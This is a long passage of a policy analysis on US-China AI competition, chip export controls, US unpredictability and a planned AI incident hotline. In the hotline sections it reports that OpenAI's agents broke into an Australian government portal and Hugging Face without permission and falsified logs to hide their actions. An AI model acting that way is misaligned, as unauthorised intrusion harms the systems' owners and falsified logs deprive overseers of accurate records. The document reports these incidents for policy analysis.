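This kind of history can show who spread a belief and who gained from it, but not that the belief is false. Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats, which is a good reason to discount the companies' claims. China's plans and its use of chips are stronger evidence that it isn't racing.

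### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's proposal on 14 September 2026, saying that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He neither offered nor explicitly ruled out a Chinese slowdown. The day before, a senior Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation.

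A government racing to superintelligence would have rejected Amodei's plan, but a government with no interest in superintelligence might have rejected it too, because the plan would keep advanced chips from China. Beijing's reaction to a proposal that slowed both countries without new restrictions on China would be better evidence of whether China is racing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

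China's main proposal for global AI governance is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it suggested in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO now has a headquarters city and a broad mission to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its aims, as Chinese state media have described them, do not include limits on frontier models or inspections.

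There is a case for taking WAICO at face value. China has been working towards it for years, proposing a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a governance action plan in 2025. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and said every country needs a seat at the table. Many countries have no leading AI company and reasonably want a say. The Western alternative, the international network of AI safety institutes, also left out Chinese institutions.

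The other reading is that China wants influence. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that China has long tried to shape global standards for digital technology and challenge Western dominance of the internet's architecture. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. Officials who train in China and build on free Chinese models may come to prefer Chinese standards. Xi also called for human control of AI and objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). If other governments accepted his objection as a norm, American chip controls would be harder to defend.

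Both readings can be true, because a government can seek influence through rules that it sincerely thinks are good. The United States also wants other countries to use its technology and follow its standards. Neither reading suggests that China is racing to superintelligence. Building an organisation and training foreign officials take years, and a government that expected a decisive advantage soon would have less reason to do either, except perhaps as a cover.

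### How believing in a race can start one

Suppose China is concentrating on adoption, but American officials think it is racing. They restrict its access to chips and announce that they intend to dominate AI. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to keep China weak, so they invest heavily in domestic chips and become more secretive. American officials take both as proof that China is racing, and tighten the restrictions. Each step looks defensive to the government taking it, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

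In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States must keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, but that Chinese developers adapted by turning to hardware the controls allowed and to models that needed less computing power. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

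Talk of a race also makes it harder to argue for AI regulation inside each country. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Washington, the head of a group funded by Meta claimed that Senator Bernie Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda effort by calling for more regulation.

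The argument depends on Chinese leaders paying attention to what Americans say, but they may care more about what American AI can do. If a new model let American companies do a year's research in a month, Chinese leaders would have a reason to race even if US officials toned down their rhetoric. Toning it down is an easy precaution against an unnecessary race, but it wouldn't stop one that began because AI had become much more powerful.

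### Whether China's restraint would last

China may be holding back mainly because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals. If that is the reason, their restraint could end as Chinese chips improve. At the conference where Xi spoke about human control, Huawei showed a system that links many chips to train large models. Nvidia says that being nearly shut out of China's data-centre market has helped its competitors win customers and developers.

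If Chinese leaders are holding back because they doubt that AGI is near, an American breakthrough could suddenly change their minds, even if they were still short of chips. Aschenbrenner expected roughly this when he predicted that the Communist Party would wake up to AGI. The advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025 have since seen much more capable models.

China's restraint would last longer if its leaders want something other than superintelligence from AI. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. A government with those priorities might buy more chips and still use most of them to run factories and public services.

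All three explanations fit China's current behaviour, but they have different implications for the United States. If China is holding back because it lacks chips, chip controls would prolong its restraint, though they also encourage China to end the shortage. If it is holding back because of doubt about AGI, the controls would have little effect. An agreement would be easiest to reach before China's leaders decided they wanted superintelligence, since they would be giving up something they weren't pursuing. They would still object to terms that kept China permanently behind.

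### What would show that China had started racing

Evidence helps show whether China is racing to superintelligence or focusing on adoption only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other. Consider an analyst who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing, and then sees it build another huge data centre. If China would certainly build one if it were racing, and would have an 80 percent chance of building one if it were focusing on adoption, the analyst's estimate should rise only to about 35 percent.

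Suppose the Chinese government takes control of the leading laboratories' chips. If there is a 50 percent chance of seeing this when China is racing and a 5 percent chance when it isn't, the estimated probability that China is racing should rise from 30 to 81 percent. Looking for such a takeover and not finding one should lower it from 30 to 18 percent. These numbers are only illustrative. Data centres and ambitious speeches change the estimate much less because they are likely whether or not China is racing.

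| What to watch | What would suggest a change | The position reported by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of computing power | The state pools the leading laboratories' chips for one project | No concerted move to centralise |
| Openness | Leading laboratories stop publishing methods and weights on government orders | Most leading models are free to download |
| Chip imports | Beijing lifts its limits and sends the chips to a few laboratories | Limits on the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers |
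| Official goals | Top leaders set a date for reaching AGI | A promise to "explore development paths" |
| Global rules | China accepts outside tests of its own frontier models | WAICO's broad aims, with no inspections announced |

The first four changes would point towards a race, and the last would be good evidence that China's interest in safety rules was sincere. Openness is probably the most telling sign at present, because a country seeking a decisive advantage would be foolish to give its best models to its rivals. But a company might also stop releasing its models because it wanted to charge for them, so an order covering several companies would be much stronger evidence of a race than one company's decision. A secret military project might show none of these signs, but it would still need a lot of electricity, many chips and some of the country's best researchers, and foreign intelligence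 agencies could look for all of them.

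## What an unpredictable United States does to each strategy

Chinese officials must make the same kind of judgement about the United States. They can count American data centres, but they also need to guess what Washington will want from AI next year, and whether the next president would honour a promise from Donald Trump.

A government can change course and still be predictable if it announces the new direction and keeps to it, because other countries can then adjust. Some changes in US policy since January 2025 have been of this kind, but several US decisions on AI have lasted only weeks or months.

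### A declared change of direction

The Trump administration released its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* on 4 December 2025, according to the law and national security site Lawfare. In it, the administration declares that the days of America holding up the world order "like Atlas" are over. It wants allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions and expects NATO members to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence. It objects to international organisations that, in its view, erode national sovereignty. It also counts the worldwide success of American technology and standards, particularly in AI, as a vital interest.

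Other passages ought to reassure Beijing. The administration rejects global domination as an American goal and wants good relations with other countries without imposing democracy on them, which is very different from the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024. But it also lists a "still nimble political system that can course correct" first among American advantages, and a government that had just signed an agreement with Washington might worry that the US would change course on that too.

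In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says they no longer served American interests. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists all 66, including the UN climate convention and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. Few have much to do with AI, though the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, through which governments report their weapons sales to each other, come close. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for proposals to inspect AI projects, is not on the list. BusinessDay notes that Trump had already begun withdrawing the country from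 the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement.

Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement twice. He announced the first withdrawal in 2017, and Biden rejoined in 2021. In 2018 Trump abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. In 2019 he left the INF Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up a class of land-based missiles. This withdrawal is weaker evidence of unpredictability, because the Obama administration had accused Russia of breaking the treaty five years earlier and NATO supported the decision to leave.

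Senate approval does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Obama never submitted the Iran deal or the Paris Agreement to the Senate as treaties, which made them easy to abandon. But the Senate did approve the INF Treaty, by 93 votes to 5, and the UN climate convention, and Trump decided to leave both without seeking its approval.

### Changing rules for chips

American controls on AI chips have changed direction more often than the country's treaty commitments:

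| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden's administration bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the limits |
| January 2025 | A week before leaving office, it issues the "diffusion rule", which would limit chip exports to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump's administration stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, by requiring licences |
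| May 2025 | It announces the end of the diffusion rule two days before companies have to comply |
| July–August 2025 | It lets Nvidia sell the H20 again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much more powerful H200, in return for 25 percent |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

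Werbach thinks the Biden and Trump administrations have more in common on AI than their styles suggest, and both have kept the best chips from China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200, by then Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy. The policy reversals have mostly concerned the chips just below the best, and what the United States should get for selling them.

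In a single week of November 2026, a Chinese official could find evidence that the United States was both tightening and loosening its chip controls. The latest restrictions came on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a rule that requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. That week Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He had also reportedly put off tougher limits, and told reporters that you wouldn't want to "insult China just before you get there". Bessent, however, had complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia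 chips.

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company had to shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

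The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, and that the technique had turned up minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it also complained that the letter gave no details, and a foreign customer would have known no more than Anthropic did.

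Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

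The affair is a setback for anyone who wants other countries to rely on American AI. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Japan that had built its software around Fable lost it overnight, for reasons it couldn't check. But the affair also removes one doubt about whether the United States could carry out an agreement with China. Within hours and without new legislation, an American president can stop a leading company from offering a model. If he promised Beijing a limit on the release of some kind of model, he could probably enforce it, at least for as long as he wanted to. The affair doesn't show whether he could enforce a limit on training models inside a laboratory, since the June order only stopped people from using existing models.

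### Guardrails and the midterms

In mid-September 2026 Trump opposed any new restrictions on AI, writing that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he and the leaders of several AI companies signed a White House accord on internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

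On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Within a week, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). *'China has no guardrails'* (Financial Express) reports that he was also ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. But on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*).

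These statements are more consistent than they look, because Trump dislikes rules made by international bodies but is willing to make deals in person, whether with company executives or with Xi. That preference has been fairly steady. It makes American membership of a global AI regulator very unlikely under Trump, but leaves room for a bargain between him and Xi.

The election has so far changed less than one might expect from the numbers. Once the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats can block bills, investigate the administration and hold up appointments, as Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) explains. To override Trump's veto of an AI law, they would need two thirds of each house, including about 35 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate. Trump therefore still decides most of what the United States offers China. In the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling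 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said the result hadn't altered Trump's basic approach to China. However, the Global Times is a state newspaper and was unlikely to print a gloomier view on the day of a summit.

### What an American promise is worth

Unreliability most obviously weakens the case for an agreement with the United States, because the other side may make its concessions and get little back. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 a year to China and is meant to last eight years from January 2027, two under Trump and six under his successors. China must first give up something worth 50, which it can't recover. It gets back 80 if the agreement lasts, but only 20 if the next president drops it in 2029. China should therefore sign only if it thinks the agreement has at least an even chance of surviving.

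Now suppose China gives up 6.25 a year, and stops if the United States stops. It still gives up 50 over the full eight years, but it comes out 3.75 ahead in every year the agreement lasts, whatever happens in 2029. So an unreliable partner is a serious obstacle to some agreements but hardly affects others. The two sides can keep warning each other about accidents for as long as both find it useful. Opening a secret laboratory to inspectors is more like giving up everything at the start, because a country can't take back what the inspectors learn.

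A long pause in developing superintelligence falls between the two. Each government could resume work if the other did, so neither would have to bear the full loss at once. But a government could not recover the time it lost to a rival that had secretly kept working. How much confidence each government needs also depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, as in the models of racing.

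Iran is the example Chinese officials are most likely to have in mind. It accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, the United States left the deal three years later, and the two countries have been at war since February 2026. The collapse of the deal alone doesn't explain the war, because much else happened in between, and China is much harder to attack. Even so, the precedent is unlikely to encourage a government that is considering giving up a source of strength in exchange for an American promise.

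In November, Trump assured Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance expires with Trump's term in January 2029, so Beijing may try to get as much as it can before then. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But a deal that depended so much on two men's friendship would be an obvious target for the next president, especially one who had campaigned against it.

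### Misreadings and channels of communication

OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If they had broken into a Chinese one, officials in Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether the American government had ordered it. They would have looked for clues in American policy but found few, because that policy changes every few weeks. This could easily lead to the misjudgements in Fearon's model of war.

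An unpredictable United States makes direct communication more valuable. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Bessent has described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

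If Chinese officials have stopped believing American statements in general, they won't believe one just because it arrived by hotline. They could still use facts that their own engineers can check, such as which servers an attack came from and when the company shut them down. The hotline would do more good carrying these technical records than assurances about what Washington intended.

A more suspicious government might have taken the chip rule of 16 November as a deliberate insult before the summit, particularly since Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the restrictions, sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing understood that the rule resulted from divisions within the administration. Xi welcomed Trump warmly, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but did not immediately take any. Beijing seems to have managed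 without a hotline, but governments have days to think about a trade rule and might not have that long after an AI accident.

### Deals that a hawk can sell

Richard Nixon's record as an anti-communist protected him politically when he went to Beijing in 1972. Voters assume that a hawk who makes peace has good reasons, but suspect that a dove who does so is too trusting. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) applies this reasoning to arms control. It argues that a dovish president can get an agreement approved, but has to concede more to hawkish politicians to win their support. In 2010, for example, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion for America's nuclear weapons complex while he was trying to win Republican votes for the New START treaty with Russia. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

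Trump might be able to get an AI agreement with China more easily than a Democratic president could. A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for it, it would need up to 13 Republicans. Republican senators would find it much easier to vote for Trump's treaty than for a Democrat's. Trump has also spent years insisting that America must beat China, so he could present a limit on AI as a victory, and people who would have called the same limit a surrender under Biden would believe him.

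But this is an argument for a hawkish president, and a hawk can be predictable. Ronald Reagan negotiated the INF Treaty, and his reputation as a hawk helped him sell it at home. Trump's unpredictability also lets him drop a position he held two months ago without much embarrassment, as he did with guardrails. But he can drop an agreement just as easily, and he withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty.

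Trump also loses the advantage of being a hawk if other hawks stop seeing him as one. He has sold China better chips than Biden would have, and his public hug with Xi won't have reassured anyone who thinks he is soft on Beijing. An informal agreement with Xi wouldn't need Republican votes in the Senate, but his successor could abandon it without anyone's approval.

### Competition and deterrence need consistency too

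People who distrust agreements also depend on American promises for their own strategy, though they sometimes cite American unreliability in support of their view. Aschenbrenner's eventual bargain with China depends on a promise that would have to bind future presidents. Long before that bargain, the United States would have to keep its chip controls in place for years.

Chip controls that come and go may be worse for the United States than either strict controls or none. A ban gives China a reason to build its own chips. Lifting the ban gives Chinese companies the computing power they were missing but doesn't remove that reason, since the next ban could come at any time. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200 and thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the reversals have done limited harm so far.

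American controls also depend on allies. The machines that make advanced chips come largely from Dutch and Japanese companies, and the United States has pressed both governments to restrict sales to China. In its National Security Strategy, the White House offers better treatment in trade, technology sharing and arms purchases to countries that align their export controls with its own. If an ally accepts, its companies lose Chinese customers. The ally will want assurance that Washington won't later let American companies sell to those customers in return for a share of the revenue, as Trump did with the H20 and H200 chips.

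Defenders of Trump's approach can answer that flexibility gives him something to bargain with. A ban he might lift gives Beijing a reason to keep exporting rare earths, which American industry needs, while a permanent ban is no use in a negotiation. This is a reasonable way to conduct a trade dispute, but it makes less sense if a few months' lead in AI could decide the future of the world, because the United States would be trading part of its lead for soybean sales and minerals.

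Deterrence is harder to judge. An adversary may hesitate to provoke a president it can't predict, so Trump's unpredictability might make Beijing more careful over Taiwan. But a threat works only if the other side believes it can avoid punishment by behaving well. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, for instance, China would have to believe that American hackers would leave its laboratories alone if it didn't try to dominate AI, and an unpredictable United States makes that harder to believe.

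An unpredictable United States does the least harm to Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of riding out the danger. Backup power for data centres and better defences against hackers work whether or not anyone trusts the United States, and states and companies can pay for some of them. But they take years to build, so a president who cancelled a predecessor's programme could waste much of the money.

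### How allies and middle powers have responded

The Biden administration saw American AI as something to share with countries that accepted common commitments. Under Trump, Werbach writes, "American AI" has come to mean AI that runs on technology the United States controls, chiefly its chips and models. A country can now get American AI without sharing American views on safety or rights, but it has less say in how Washington uses that control.

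The June order showed how this could affect even a close ally. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic, the order covered any foreign national, and the institute's British staff lost access along with everyone else. The US government might have made an exception if anyone had asked. In the final week of the restrictions, it let more than 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, but Bove reports that all the companies were based in the United States.

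Several governments had already begun looking for alternatives. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. At a summit in Paris that month, China joined about 60 countries in signing a declaration on AI, while the United States and Britain declined. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so it wouldn't have to choose between dominant powers and giant cloud companies.

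None of these governments has given up American technology, and none could do so quickly, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But they are seeking alternatives in case they lose access to it. Indonesia joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and four months later the United States put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. The rule exempts American companies, so an Indonesian firm that wants these chips can wait for a licence, rent them from an American cloud company or look to China for an alternative. Each new restriction makes the Chinese offer somewhat more attractive, even to countries that would prefer to buy American technology.

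This hedging has mixed effects on cooperation. Werbach expects China's influence in international organisations to grow as the United States turns away from them, though he adds that the organisations may matter less. Middle powers could keep work on common safety tests going while Washington loses interest, so that an American president who wanted to rejoin in 2029 could do so. But they can't limit frontier AI by themselves, because they build very little of it.

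### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That norm has since been through a change of American president. It was recorded as a sentence in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, with no treaty, inspections or penalties, although Werbach describes it as a signed agreement.

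Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons has been broadened under Trump, even though Biden had only two months left in office when he made it and Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI on the first day of the new term. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". This covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, since an officer who had thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would count as "involved".

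There is less public evidence for the new agreement than for the old one, and it comes mainly from Bessent's television interview. In Xinhua's report of the summit, as relayed by the Global Times, Xi said AI must always remain under human control but did not mention armed forces. The two governments may therefore understand the agreement differently.

Still, the norm has survived under Trump, who threw out most of Biden's AI policy, most likely because it required so little of either country. Neither wanted to let a computer control its nuclear weapons in the first place, neither gave up a weapon, and neither needed to trust the other in order to keep control of its own forces. Trump also didn't have to defend Biden's work, since he could announce the principle again as his own. Other norms that governments would follow anyway, such as keeping AI models out of terrorists' hands, might survive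 in the same way. The Lima statement is much weaker evidence that a limit on frontier AI would last, because such a limit would require both countries to keep making sacrifices and would tempt each new president to drop it.

### Telling which effect is stronger

Since Trump returned to office, China has agreed to more on AI than it did under Biden, whose government held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Having a hawk as president may have helped open talks, but AI also became much more capable in those two years, and the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed both governments. Those changes might have led Beijing to accept the same channel from a steadier president.

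The terms China asks for would be more revealing. If its negotiators worry about American reliability, they will prefer short agreements with immediate benefits and refuse anything they can't undo. If they offered a concession that would benefit China only after 2029, that would suggest they trust the United States more than its record seems to justify. A trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, which will show whether they can renew even a short agreement.

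The best evidence on the misreading argument would come from a real incident. Investigators could compare what Chinese officials believed before and after the Americans contacted them, and check whether the message changed what they did. A Senate vote would test the hawk's advantage at home. If Republicans who had opposed every limit on AI supported one negotiated by Trump, his reputation would have helped win their votes. If they rejected it, or if he never dared to submit it, the advantage would be smaller than claimed.

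The damage to the strategy of competition should appear in contracts. Companies outside the United States might start insisting on the right to switch to another model, or pay for a weaker one that they can run on their own computers. Dutch and Japanese officials might also become slower to match new American export controls. Some of this would happen under any president, because nobody likes to depend on one supplier, so a sudden increase soon after an American policy reversal would be stronger evidence that unpredictability was the cause than a gradual one.

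## Whether rivals can make AI agreements that hold

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything either builds. Such modest promises suit two governments that doubt each other's word, because neither would lose much if the other abandoned them.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

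Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, but does not mention AI. The following week, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

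US and Chinese trade negotiators have taken up AI. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the Biden-era talks followed a diplomatic and scientific track, whereas trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI. They thought the change made practical sense because the trade teams meet often and reliably. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first session took place during the September trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). But if the trade talks break down, the AI talks may stop too. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

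Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh out of eight. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

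The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a term both leaders accepted | "AI Dialogue" |
| Where it should lead | It must not "drift toward global governance" | It is a pathway to global governance, with the UN at the centre |
| AI in the armed forces | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always stay under human control, with no reference to armed forces |

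The difference over the name is mostly harmless. China's Foreign Ministry kept its own wording but said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The disagreement about where the dialogue should lead could cause more trouble. In a post quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out any move towards global governance. Days after the summit, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a central role for the UN (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Both sides can be satisfied while they are only talking, but if somebody proposes a common standard, American officials may see it as a step towards the global governance that Kratsios warned about.

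In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had earlier suggested that they might discuss how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody could control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups.

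Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks. The two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole rather than AI specifically. The account contains nothing about how the incident channel would work. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

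Bessent's announcement about military AI went further, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent also described its scope inconsistently, applying it in one interview to "any military decisions" AI makes and later only to a "major military operation" (The Straits Times). Only the broader version would prohibit a drone from choosing its own target in the middle of a battle.

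The same day, Trump and Xi agreed to a four-point declaration with Vladimir Putin. It affirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks but sets no date for them, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). None of the four points concerns AI. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

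### Making the incident channel work

A hotline is useful only if officials know when to use it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in September that it was unclear what kind of incident would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

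If the two governments reported every unauthorised login, the Chinese might miss an important American warning among notices about minor faults. A government that reported every mistake by its own companies would also reveal their weaknesses to its rival. But if the threshold for reporting were as high as a hospital closure, the warning would come after the damage. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

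A government can't warn anyone about an incident until it knows what happened, so Triolo wants both countries to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home first. A California law passed in 2025 gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is far too slow for a hotline. The companies themselves may not know in time either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, the attack ended on 13 July and the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had a week to decide for itself who was behind the attack.

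The agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. This weakens the case for relying on technical records instead of trust. Officials in Beijing would want to compare American records with those from the Chinese computers under attack, and both governments would need engineers who could do this quickly. Triolo recommends dedicated technical staff for this.

The Cold War hotline took this kind of preparation. Washington and Moscow signed the agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August. It used teleprinters because written messages give translators and advisers time to think and are harder to misunderstand than phone calls. Operators tested it around the clock. Leaders used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when American and Soviet warships were close together in the Mediterranean and each government wanted to explain what its fleet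 was doing.

A hotline call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. Chinese officials may stay silent to show anger, or because the top leadership hasn't yet decided what to say. Sending routine notices through technical staff would help, because they could pass on the facts of an accident without waiting for a political decision. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would make an exception for incidents affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, which she thinks both leaders should hear about quickly.

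### The UN and the military-AI summits

Most countries are not part of these talks, and the bodies that do include them have little power over the two leading AI powers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

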